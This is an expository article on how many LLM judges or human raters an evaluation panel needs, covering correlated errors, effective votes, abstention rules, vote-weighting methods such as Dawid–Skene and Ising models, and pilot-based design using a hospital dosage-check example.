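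Dooskin then let the panel abstain unless at least 80% of the votes agreed. The panel gave a verdict on 49% of the tests, and on the significant ones kappa rose to 0.31 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.56). The evidence for a gain from abstention is uncertain because Dooskin compared four thresholds after seeing the results, and only this one had an interval that excluded zero on the significant tests.

A follow-up on 109 other tests required a unanimous vote, a stricter rule that was fixed in advance. The panel gave 33 verdicts and scored a kappa of −0.10. It was right on 75.8% of them, whereas always choosing the new version would have been right on 93.9%. Dooskin calculates that a test of this rule needs about 140 verdicts, so the result neither confirms nor rules out the earlier gain.

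On the 31 tests where this run and an earlier one were both unanimous, their verdicts always matched. In one case, all 36 votes across two panels favoured an interactive sign-up process over the plain form that had actually won.

Dooskin estimates that 16 votes were worth only 1.9 to 2.6 independent ones. The confidence threshold therefore worked almost as well with fewer votes. On all the tests, including those with unreliable labels, nine votes gave a kappa of 0.26 at 46% coverage, compared with 0.28 at 49% for the full panel. Requiring three votes to be unanimous gave 0.22 at 56%. Using two models helped slightly. Requiring the Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro panels to both be unanimous gave a kappa of 0.39 at 21% coverage, compared with 0.31 at 25% for Flash alone.

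People did no better. Dooskin showed 15 practitioners, each with at least two years of experience, 50 tests with significant results. The old page had won half of the tests and the new page the other half. The practitioners were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority was right on 24 of the 50 tests. Yet they agreed with each other far more than chance would predict, with an average kappa of 0.53 between pairs. Dooskin estimates that the 15 practitioners held about 1.8 effective votes.

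Dooskin's results undermine the idea that only language models share mistakes, but they come from a single small study of a task that may be close to impossible. They also measure the correlation between votes, while Kohli's measure the correlation between errors. The two can differ widely, because raters who are always right agree perfectly without sharing any errors. They are close for raters near chance on an evenly balanced set of questions, so the figure for the human experts is the easier one to compare with Kohli's.

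### Newer and differently built judges

A larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), examined more than 350 models and suggests that better models don't necessarily make more independent mistakes. On some benchmarks, models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time, according to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) summarises the study as finding that larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

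Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, make different mistakes from language models. They compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three recent language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) on grading outputs against written criteria. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets, 84 in all, and checked the three language models' verdicts on the same items. Of these 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

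Disputed gold labels may explain part of this. On the datasets with several human raters, the raters disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. The most confident errors are also an extreme selection, but across all of Jev's errors, the language models still repeated its answer more often than expected on each of the seven datasets, by 19 to 34 percentage points on six of them. Panels that took the median of the judges' grades were never reliably more accurate than the best single judge. This held when the language models reasoned for longer and when more expensive models from the same companies replaced them.

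Panels can also do much worse than their best member. In *STRIVE*, Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026) had language models grade how plausible an event is on a four-step scale. The hardest events were implausible but related to something normal, such as a hockey player catching a soccer ball with his hands on a soccer field. A majority vote of six model setups that were fairly good at these events was right on 48% of them, while the best of the six was right on 57%. For five weaker setups, the majority vote was right on 33% and the best setup on 47%.

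There were only 30 hard events, so the gaps amount to about three and four events. Several setups were the same model with and without extra reasoning, which raises the correlation within a group. Most of the judges were right on less than half of these events, and majority voting works poorly with such judges even if their errors are independent. The weaker group's errors were less correlated than the stronger group's (0.28 compared with 0.49), but its majority fell further behind its best member.

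### When a panel beats a single judge

Verga and colleagues argued for panels in 2024 because theirs did better than single large judges on six datasets. Kohli notes that they compared their panels with the average individual judge, not the best one. The two findings are therefore compatible, since a panel can correct one model's peculiarities and still be held back by its weaker members.

*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) shows the same pattern. It used three models to grade chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Agreement with a human consensus, measured by kappa, was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. The majority vote of the three scored 0.74, which is 0.08 above the average judge. Using all three would therefore help an operator who didn't know which model was best, but an operator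 who knew could use Gemini alone, with a third as many votes.

A panel can also outperform other automated methods. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested how well model judges validate sets of sentence pairs in which one sentence should be better than the other. On a Quebec French set, a panel casting three votes was the best of seven automated validators at finding problem pairs, but it only matched one human judge and did worse than three.

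The table covers the panels with comparable figures. The effective votes for LLMBar and the plausibility task are calculated from the reported correlations. The correlations for the web-page tests are between votes.

| Task | Raters | Correlation | Effective votes | Single rater | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 | 67.5% average, 71.8% best | 72.0% |
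| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Same 9 models | 0.35 | 2.4 | 84.2% best | 77.7% |
| Better explanation (AlphaNLI) | Same 9 models | 0.33 | 2.5 | 91.2% best | 88.7% |
| Better response (RewardBench) | Same 9 models | 0.44 | 2.0 | 95.5% best | 92.7% |
| Misleading comparisons (LLMBar) | 5 runs of Qwen3-1.7B | 0.94–0.97 | 1.0 | 46.3% | 48.2% |
| Plausibility, hardest events | 6 stronger model setups | 0.49 | 1.7 | 43–57% | 48% |
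| Plausibility, hardest events | 5 weaker model setups | 0.28 | 2.4 | 23–47% | 33% |
| Web-page tests | 16 votes from one Gemini model | 0.34–0.51 | 1.9–2.6 | Not reported | Kappa 0.14 |
| Web-page tests | 15 human experts | 0.54 | 1.8 | 48.5% average | 48% |
| Replies to users with psychosis | 3 models | Not reported | Not reported | Kappa 0.56–0.75 | Kappa 0.74 |

None of these panels has much more than two and a half effective votes, but their accuracy ranges from 33% to 92.7%, so an operator needs to measure both effective votes and accuracy.

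### Why agreement doesn't show accuracy

Many benchmarks now use model panels to produce their scores. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI systems answer questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Experts break each reference answer into separate claims, and three models (GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) decide by majority vote whether a system's response makes each claim.

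As evidence that the panel is reliable, Shaik and colleagues report that any two of its three judges reach the same verdict as the full panel on 78–89% of claims. But when two of three judges agree, their answer is the majority verdict by definition, even if both make the same mistake. Shaik and colleagues also point out that no pair matches the panel on every claim, so each judge sometimes casts a deciding vote, which could either correct a mistake or introduce one.

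Their other evidence is that the scores barely change when the panel grades the same responses again, with a standard deviation of 0.15 to 0.18 percentage points across 5,414 claims. Averaging over so many claims hides a good deal of inconsistency, since a panel that decided about 260 of them by coin toss would still have a standard deviation of 0.15 points. Consistent mistakes, such as the unanimous and repeatable errors about web pages, add no variation.

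The judges see the question, the claim and the response, but not the original file. Shaik and colleagues reason that experts have already checked the claims, so the judges only need to decide whether the response states them. This makes the task easier and probably reduces errors. But if an expert's claim is wrong, all three judges can apply it correctly and still mark a correct response as wrong.

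High agreement with human labels can be misleading too, if the items that matter are rare. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, some model validators agreed with the human majority on 93.7–95.3% of the English sentence pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five human judges (93.4%). Yet they found only 9–20% of the problem pairs, while a single human judge found 47%. As with a rater who passes every paragraph, their agreement is high because most of the pairs are sound.

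## Which rater to add, and how to weigh the votes

Nine judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes on MNLI. An operator choosing one more rater should therefore estimate how often that rater would be right on the items on which the current panel disagrees, which can differ a lot from the rater's overall accuracy.

### What the next vote adds

Suppose the hospital has two raters, A and B, each right 80% of the time, whose errors are unrelated. If a coin flip breaks ties, the pair is also right on 80% of paragraphs. The hospital can add either C or D. C is also right 80% of the time but tends to repeat A's mistakes. It errs on 80% of the paragraphs that A gets wrong and only 5% of those that A gets right, so the correlation between their errors is 0.75. D is right only 70% of the time, but its errors are unrelated to the others'.

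| A | B | Probability | Probability that C is also right | Probability that D is also right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.64 | 0.608 | 0.448 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.152 | 0.112 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.16 | 0.032 | 0.112 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.04 | 0.008 | 0.028 |

A third vote decides the verdict only when A and B split, as in the two middle rows. Across those rows, the probability that A and B split and C is right totals 0.184, compared with 0.224 for D. The panel is therefore right on 82.4% of paragraphs with C and 86.4% with D. C is right on only 57.5% of the split paragraphs, so any rater with an accuracy above 57.5% and errors unrelated to those of A and B would be a better addition than C.

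Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, measure a rater's value by how many bits of information its vote adds about the right answer, given the votes already held. If errors don't depend on which answer is right, this value is the information in the vote alone, minus its overlap with the other votes, plus the dependence between its errors and theirs. For C and D, the formula gives:

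| Bits per paragraph | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Information in the vote alone | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Overlap with A's and B's votes | −0.61 | −0.06 |
| Dependence between errors | +0.35 | 0 |
| New information | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The last term is positive because an operator who knows how the raters' errors coincide can interpret the votes better. Turkmen and colleagues prove that when errors are unrelated, the best panel of a given size consists of the most accurate raters. When errors are correlated, they propose adding raters one at a time, choosing whichever brings the most new information. They report that this method beats choosing by accuracy alone in tests on medical questions, general knowledge questions and film reviews.

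A real panel shows the same effect. When Kohli removed one judge at a time in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the largest gain came from dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was about as accurate as the average judge, but its errors often matched those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. Because this was the best of nine removals, part of the gain (95% interval 0.1 to 2.6 points) may be luck.

### Random noise and lasting bias

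Another run of the same model can correct only some of its errors. For repeated runs, the variance of a right-or-wrong score has two parts:

pq = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ across items.

The first part is random noise, which more runs average out. The second part comes from items on which the model is consistently better or worse than its average, and more runs don't reduce it. The error correlation ρ is the second part's share of the total variance. At the 0.95 typical of Qwen3's repeated runs on LLMBar, noise makes up 5% of the variance, and at MiniMax's 0.7 it makes up 30%. To reduce the rest, the operator has to change something that affects the model's usual answer.

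Collecting votes in both answer orders cancels a judge's preference for the first answer but adds no evidence about which answer is better. Adding another model may not cancel that preference, because the new model may share it. On RewardBench, all nine of Kohli's judges favoured the answer labelled A, even though the prompt included a warning against this.

A different prompt may help more than a different model, but the evidence is mixed. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave five small open-weight models (models that anyone can download) two prompts each. One asked which response was better, and the other had the model grade both responses before comparing them. On RewardBench, the correlation between the same model's errors under the two prompts was 0.078 lower than the correlation between different models' errors. On UltraFeedback, it was 0.19 higher.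 Kohli's test of reworded prompts doesn't resolve this, because it changed the prompt for all nine judges at once instead of mixing prompts within a panel.

### Other models, people and tools

Switching to another company's model often changes little. The table compares several ways of varying the judges, though the tasks and the judges' accuracy differ between rows.

| What differs between the two raters | Error correlation | Measured by |
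|---|---|---|
| Only the run | 0.66–0.97 | Yang and colleagues |
| Only the random seed used in training | 0.36–0.39 | Hossain and colleagues |
| The model, but not the company | 0.44 on MNLI | *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* |
| The company | 0.39 on MNLI | *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* |
| The company, leading models only | 0.42 on RewardBench | Hossain and colleagues |
| One leading model, one small open-weight model | 0.07 on RewardBench | Hossain and colleagues |

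*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports a much larger comparison, in which two models were more likely to agree on wrong answers if they shared a developer or base architecture. But when Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93.

The correlation of 0.07 between the errors of leading and small models is low partly because their accuracy differs, so it is a weaker reason to mix them than it looks. The leading judges erred on about 11% of pairs and the small ones on 34%. With those error rates, the correlation couldn't exceed 0.49 even if the small model repeated every error the leading one made.

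Hossain and colleagues compared a panel of six leading and five small judges with a panel of only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On RewardBench, the mixed panel had more effective votes (3.8 against 1.4), but its majority was right on fewer pairs (91.5% against 93.3%). On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about the safety of responses, the mixed panel's majority was right more often (71.3% against 68.0%). At the hospital's prices, that gain is worth 0.033 per item, which is less than the 0.04 that the eight extra votes cost.

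People can catch errors that models miss, as a single human judge did in the test of sentence pairs. But Dooskin's web-page experts agreed on wrong answers about as much as models do, so human errors aren't necessarily independent either.

A tool is most likely to help if it checks the answer in a different way. For example, a program that reads the dose from the leaflet's digital text wouldn't be misled by a faintly printed decimal point. Using another kind of model is much less certain to help. Rao and Callison-Burch found that language models repeated 44.4% of one decision model's confident errors on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, compared with an expected 24.8%. They found a much higher overlap, 96%, for Jev on other datasets, so overlap has to be measured for each task.

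### Weighting votes by accuracy

The hospital should weight each rater's vote by log(p/q), where p is the probability that the rater is right and q = 1 − p. Each independent vote multiplies the odds by p/q, and logarithms turn that multiplication into addition. With natural logs, the weight is 0.41 at p = 0.6, 1.39 at p = 0.8 and 2.20 at p = 0.9.

In Shapley and Grofman's example, two voters are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time. Under these weights, the two better voters decide whenever they agree, and a majority of the other three decides when they don't. The weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time (0.81 + 0.18 × 0.648), more often than the simple majority or the best voter alone.

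The weights require known accuracies. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method in 1979 that estimates them without gold labels. For pass-or-fail votes, it works as follows:

1. Give each paragraph a provisional probability of being sound, such as its share of pass votes.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate how often each rater passes sound paragraphs and how often they pass faulty ones.
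3. Recalculate each paragraph's probability from the votes, using the estimated rates and the estimated share of sound paragraphs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose a rater passes three paragraphs whose provisional probabilities of being sound are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and fails one with 0.6. The expected number of sound paragraphs is 3.0, of which the rater passed 2.4, or 80%. The expected number of faulty ones is 1.0, of which the rater passed 0.6, or 60%. In the next step, a pass from this rater multiplies the odds that a paragraph is sound by 0.8/0.6, and a fail multiplies them by 0.2/0.4.

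The method works well when the judges are independent, as it assumes. In simulations in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, the method raised accuracy from 59.7% to 72.6% for six independent judges of very uneven quality, but only from 99.5% to 99.7% for six uniformly good judges.

Both methods go wrong when one rater copies another. Suppose A and B are independent raters with p = 0.8, and a third rater always copies A. If A and the copy pass a paragraph that B fails, the true odds are even, but log-odds weighting counts A's vote twice and gives odds of four to one. Dawid–Skene does worse because it treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. With enough paragraphs, it would estimate that A and the copy are always right and that B is right only 68% of the time, which is how often B agrees with A, so B's vote would no longer affect the result.

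### When agreement points to the other answer

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan address this in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*. An Ising model, originally a description of magnets whose neighbours tend to align, includes a term for each pair of raters. If vⱼ is 1 when rater j passes the paragraph and 0 otherwise, the log-probability of a set of votes, given the true answer, is

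constant + Σ hⱼvⱼ + Σ Wⱼₖvⱼvₖ,

where the second sum runs over pairs. The term hⱼ reflects rater j's own tendency to pass. A positive Wⱼₖ makes raters j and k more likely to pass the same paragraph than their separate tendencies would suggest, and a negative one makes this less likely.

If the pair terms are the same for sound and faulty paragraphs, they cancel when the operator compares the two answers. The best rule is then still a weighted vote, with weights that allow for the correlation. If the pair terms differ, agreement between two raters is evidence in its own right. A poster for *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* describes a case in which two judges tend to agree under one true answer and disagree under the other. For instance, two models might both accept the same outdated stock phrase in faulty paragraphs but object to different details in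 sound ones:

| Votes of the two models | Probability if sound | Probability if faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| One passes | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Both fail | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Each model passes 60% of sound paragraphs and 45% of faulty ones, so each is somewhat better than chance. If half the paragraphs are sound, two independent passes would mean a 64% chance that the paragraph is sound, but the models' votes are not independent, and the real chance is 38%. If a third, independent rater who is right 60% of the time votes "fail", the chance drops to 29%, even though "pass" wins the vote two to one.

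The method needs no gold labels, but it has many more quantities to estimate. With six raters and separate pair terms for each answer, there are 43, compared with 13 for Dawid–Skene. With nine raters there are 91. Balasubramanian and colleagues used between 1,000 and 3,000 unlabelled items per task and six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The accuracy figures were:

| Task | Simple majority | Weights assuming independence | Same pair terms for both answers | Separate pair terms |
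|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity of a comment | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Correctness of a summary | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

These are large gains for a change in how to count the votes, but they may be somewhat optimistic because the researchers hand-tuned the methods' settings for the best performance. In the poster's newer results, which used more judges, separate pair terms did slightly worse than shared ones on summaries (80.1% versus 80.6%), the task with the fewest items.

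### Separating quality from a shared bias

Pair terms suit raters who resemble each other in particular ways. If one feature, such as length, sways most of the panel, modeling that feature directly may be simpler. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats each judge's score as depending on both an item's true quality and confounders, which are other features that influence several judges at once.

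CARE uses the way judges' scores vary together to separate direct links between particular judges from a few hidden factors that affect many of them. It assumes the factor behind the strongest shared variation is quality, treats the others as confounders, and weights the judges by how closely their scores follow quality. A second version, CARE-Tensor, handles yes-or-no labels and preferences by comparing three groups of judges whose remaining errors are approximately independent. On a set of peer reviews, one of the confounders correlated with review length at 0.49.

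CARE's weak point is how it chooses which factor to treat as quality. If the hospital's raters all reward fluent writing, and fluency varies more than correctness, CARE could choose the fluency factor. When this is a risk, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated items to choose the factor.

CARE's headline result is a 26.8% reduction in error on UltraFeedback scores compared with a majority vote, or 9% compared with a simple average of the same scores. On all six tasks with yes-or-no labels or preferences, CARE-Tensor was more accurate than a majority vote, by 3 to 21 percentage points. Dawid–Skene beat the majority vote on three of the six but fell 15 points behind it on two others. The judges were 11 to 20 small models with at most 14 billion parameters each.

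CARE also resisted some crude tricks. When an answer consisted only of the words "Thought process:", a majority vote accepted it 67.4% of the time, and CARE-Tensor never did. When the answer was only the word "Solution", CARE-Tensor accepted it 37.1% of the time, compared with 55.8% for the majority vote.

### Why another test found almost no gain

Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reached a much more pessimistic result. Neither Dawid–Skene nor weighting by accuracy closed more than 11% of the gap between the real panel and a simulated panel of independent judges.

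| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Weighted by error correlations | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |
| Simulated independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

Accuracy weights had almost no chance of helping on MNLI. The judges were right between 64.4% and 71.8% of the time, and Kohli weighted each vote by the judge's accuracy. With those weights, the four best judges together count for less than the other five, so weighting can't overturn any five-to-four majority. Even log(p/q) weights would overturn only the split in which the four best judges oppose the other five, and only narrowly. The result is therefore weak evidence about panels whose members differ widely in accuracy, such as the simulated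 panel where Dawid–Skene gained 13 points.

Weighting votes by error correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a majority vote on AlphaNLI. Kohli left this method out of the 11% figure because it was so unstable.

The effective number of votes describes the variance of a plain average, and a rule that treats agreement differently under the two answers uses information that the average discards. Kohli, who didn't test the Ising method or CARE, therefore goes too far in arguing that no weighting can extract a third independent vote from about 2.2 effective ones. The argument does hold if the raters are interchangeable. When all raters have the same accuracy and the same correlation, Turkmen and colleagues show that even the best possible rule has a minimum error rate, under a model in which one shared normal variable causes the correlation. A simple majority of very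 many raters reaches that minimum, which is just under 15% for p = 0.8 and an error correlation of 0.4.

Several other differences between the tests could explain the conflicting results. Zhao and colleagues had numerical scores, which carry more information than votes. On one summary dataset, averaging the scores instead of counting votes raised accuracy from 60.0% to 68.3%, before any correction for bias. Length and style can also influence judges more when they grade long responses than when they grade two short sentences. Finally, people dispute many of Kohli's gold labels, and no way of weighing the votes can recover a label that is partly arbitrary.

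A simple majority remains a sensible default until someone runs all these methods on the same votes. Hossain and colleagues trained a program to choose between majority voting, a stricter majority and two rules that rank verdicts by how independent their support is. They gave it 100 human-labelled examples from each of eight factuality datasets, and it chose the simple majority for all eight.

### Whether better weights justify more raters

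Better weights add almost nothing to the cost per item, so an operator should try them before buying more votes. At the hospital's prices, the Ising method's ten-point gain on relevance would be worth 0.10 per item, the price of 20 votes. With six raters, the total cost per item would fall from 0.23 to 0.13, which is still more than the 0.10 cost of sending every item to the pharmacist. The 0.2-point gain from accuracy weights on MNLI would be worth less than the price of half a vote.

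A larger panel can also be safe with weights and still not be worth its price. Suppose the hospital could hire Shapley and Grofman's five voters at 0.005 each. A simple majority of all five would have a total cost of 0.148 per paragraph, and log(p/q) weights would cut that to 0.098. But the two best voters and one of the weaker ones are right 91.8% of the time under either rule, for a total of 0.097. Three is therefore the best number with or without weights.

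If raters are correlated, a rater who isn't worth buying under majority vote might be worth buying under the Ising method, since the poster reports that the method's advantage grew as judges were added. To check, the hospital would have to refit the weights with and without the new rater and compare the two panels on labelled paragraphs. At the hospital's prices, the extra vote is worth buying only if it raises accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

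## Choosing the number from pilot data

A trial run can give the hospital a reliable panel size when it doesn't know how often its raters make the same mistakes, which no formula can do. The trial needs paragraphs with gold labels and more votes on each than the hospital expects to use later. The hospital should first decide whether it wants a verdict on every paragraph, which takes enough votes on each to be reliable, or only wants to know which of two models writes better summaries. In the second case, it will usually learn more from one vote on each of many paragraphs.

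### Average scores need items more than votes

Suppose a model's score is the share of "pass" votes over N items with K votes each, and the operator draws a new rater at random for every vote. The variance of the score is

item variance / N + vote variance / (NK).

Item variance is how much the pass rate differs between items, and vote variance is how much votes on the same item differ. Collecting more votes per item reduces only the error from vote variance, while adding more items reduces the error from both. For a fixed total number of votes, one vote per item (K = 1) is therefore best.

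For example, if 80% of votes are "pass" and two votes on the same item have a correlation of 0.4, the item variance is 0.064 and the vote variance is 0.096. With 900 votes, the score has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points if the votes cover 900 items, 1.8 if they cover 300, and 2.7 if they cover 100.

This changes if items are expensive. If preparing an item costs f and a vote costs c, the best number of votes per item is

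K = √( (f/c) × (vote variance / item variance) ).

With the variances above, an item that costs as much as ten votes should get about four.

Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that collecting a single label for more items is also best when the aim is to find the better of two pass-or-fail classifiers using unreliable labels. The arithmetic from earlier sections shows why. When the two classifiers disagree on an item, a label that is right with probability P adds 2P − 1 on average to the correct one's lead. At p = 0.8, replacing one label with an independent majority of three raises this from 0.6 to 0.79, a factor of 1.32. But it also leaves a third as many items, which increases the random error by a larger factor, 1.73.

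Human ratings show the same pattern. According to *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), studies with one rating per document gave consistently more stable rankings than studies with two ratings per document on half as many documents.

### Bias that more items can't remove

The variance formula measures only random error. Suppose raters pass 90% of sound paragraphs and 60% of faulty ones. A model with 80% sound paragraphs will then score 84%, and one with 70% will score 81%. Unlimited votes would let the hospital measure those scores exactly, but the gap would still be three points instead of ten. If raters also prefer the worse model's style, that model can score higher.

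The formula also assumes a new rater for every vote. When one judge grades everything, its particular liking for a model affects every item. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, includes this in the error variance of a model's score. For N items and J judges, with one run each, it is

(model-by-item variance) / N + (model-by-judge variance) / J + (remaining variance) / (NJ).

The middle term doesn't contain N, so grading more items can't reduce it. Anand estimated its size from 350,000 judgments by nine language models, which graded answers on a scale from 0 to 5. Reliability here is the variance between models divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance, and 0.8 is the usual minimum. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts, reliability with one judge could not exceed 0.60, however many items it graded. With only the six current judges, the limit was 0.798.

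Changing the grading method helped more than adding judges. Using MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers cut the number of judges needed to reach 0.8 from 18 to 3. When judges compared two answers directly, the limit for one judge rose to 0.986, although an answer won 8.6 percentage points more often when shown first than when shown second. These figures don't rule out a bias shared by all the judges, because the calculation counts such a bias as a real difference between models.

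### Forest vs Tree

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) studied how to divide a budget between items and human ratings when people legitimately disagree. It simulated two models, A and B. For each item, the simulation drew label probabilities from a distribution fitted to one of five real datasets. The human ratings and model A's answers were sampled from those probabilities, and model B's answers from the same probabilities mixed with random noise. The paper then looked for the smallest total number of ratings that would let a statistical test tell A from B.

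The number of raters needed depends on how the operator compares the models. In the table below, which gives results with 30% noise, "accuracy" compares each model's most common answer with the most common human rating. "Vote shares" compares the full distribution of answers, so a 60–40 split differs from a 90–10 split.

| Dataset | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: best number per item | Vote shares: total ratings | Vote shares: best number per item |
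|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness across cultures | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

When models were compared on accuracy, one or two ratings per item worked best on four of the five datasets. In one set of simulations on toxic comments, with 2,500 ratings in total, the better model had the higher accuracy 86% of the time with one rating per item and 65% of the time with ten.

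Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the usual one to five ratings per item are often too few, and that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten. That advice doesn't fit a dosage check, where there is one right answer and the accuracy columns apply.

Even for opinions, there is reason to be cautious about using very large numbers of ratings per item. A total of 1,000 ratings at 120 per item covers about eight comments, and 250 at 240 per item covers one tweet. So few items can be enough in the simulation because model B differs from the human ratings on every item. A real model may fail only on certain kinds of item, and a sample of eight could easily miss them. The confidence intervals for vote shares were also narrowest with far fewer ratings per item, five to eight on four datasets and one on the fifth. Pandita and colleagues haven't tested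 their recommendations on newly collected ratings.

The simulation also treats raters as interchangeable. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) models how individual raters behave and finds that significant results then require larger budgets.

### A pilot for item verdicts

A hospital that needs a verdict on each paragraph can choose its panel as follows:

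1. Set the costs of a false pass, a false fail, an abstention and a vote. The cost of an error should include its wider consequences. For a wrong boxing decision, Libby and Glass mention angry fans, lost revenue and legal trouble as well as the prize.
2. Take a random sample of paragraphs, obtain gold labels for them, and collect more votes on each than the final panel is likely to use. Record which rater cast each vote.
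3. For every panel size and vote threshold, draw subsets of the recorded votes and calculate how often the panel would have passed a faulty paragraph, failed a sound one or abstained.
4. Multiply these rates by their costs, add the cost of the votes, and pick the cheapest design.
5. Test that design on fresh paragraphs.

The gold labels should come from a better source than another vote. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) shows that a larger panel isn't guaranteed to be a more reliable proxy for the true labels, and advises managers to obtain true labels even if only for a sample of items.

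Repeated calls to a model also need checking. In Anand's study, the service that relayed the calls at first returned a stored copy of an earlier answer for 99.8% of the repeats. Anand found this from the response identifiers, without which the judges would have looked perfectly consistent.

### Drawing panels from recorded votes

Suppose six of the nine votes on a paragraph are correct. There are C(9, 3) = 84 ways to choose three of the nine. All three votes are correct in 20 of these, and exactly two are correct in 15 × 3 = 45. The majority of three randomly chosen votes is therefore correct with probability 65/84, or about 0.77.

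The hospital repeats this for every paragraph and averages the results. Each panel's votes all come from the same paragraph, so if eight of nine raters missed a faint decimal point, nearly every panel drawn from them will miss it too. The binomial formula uses one average accuracy for all paragraphs, so it doesn't account for these shared errors. The subset method also doesn't require estimating a correlation or choosing between the copying and beta-binomial models.

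The average describes a panel picked at random from the available raters. If the hospital plans to use three particular pharmacists, it should instead score the majority vote of those three on every paragraph. To test a stopping rule, it can replay the recorded votes in random order.

Here is an invented pilot with nine votes on each of 200 paragraphs:

| Correct votes out of nine | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
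|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs | 64 | 46 | 34 | 23 | 13 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The votes are right 80% of the time, as in the earlier examples, and their error correlation is 0.21, lower than in most panels researchers have measured. The table uses the hospital's figures, with a loss of 1 for either kind of wrong verdict.

| Design | Coverage | Wrong verdicts, % of all items | Total cost from the pilot | Total cost from the binomial formula |
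|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 rater | 100% | 20.0 | 0.205 | 0.205 |
| 3 raters, majority | 100% | 14.3 | 0.158 | 0.119 |
| 3 raters, all must agree | 62.0% | 3.8 | 0.091 | 0.071 |
| 5 raters, four must agree | 78.2% | 5.0 | 0.097 | 0.057 |
| 7 raters, five must agree | 85.4% | 5.6 | 0.106 | 0.054 |
| 9 raters, majority | 100% | 10.0 | 0.145 | 0.065 |

By the binomial formula, the best design uses seven raters and requires five to agree. In the pilot, that design has a higher loss than sending every paragraph to the senior pharmacist (0.1). The design with the lowest loss uses three raters and gives a verdict only when they all agree. The loss assigned to an abstention is a rough estimate, but for three raters, requiring unanimity has a lower loss than majority rule as long as an abstention's loss is below about 0.28.

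The 1,800 votes in this pilot cost 9, which is the only extra expense if the pharmacist would have checked those 200 paragraphs anyway and her labels are good enough to serve as gold. Three unanimous raters save about 0.009 per paragraph compared with sending everything to her, so the pilot would pay for itself after about 1,000 paragraphs.

### How many gold items are enough

That saving may not be real. The estimate of 3.8% wrong verdicts amounts to about eight paragraphs out of 200, so the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 2% to 8%, and the saving would disappear at 4.7%. The hospital would need about 1,700 gold labels to measure the rate to within 0.9 percentage points, the gap between 3.8% and 4.7%. A pilot of 200 is enough to reject the nine-rater majority, but not to show that three unanimous raters are cheaper than the pharmacist.

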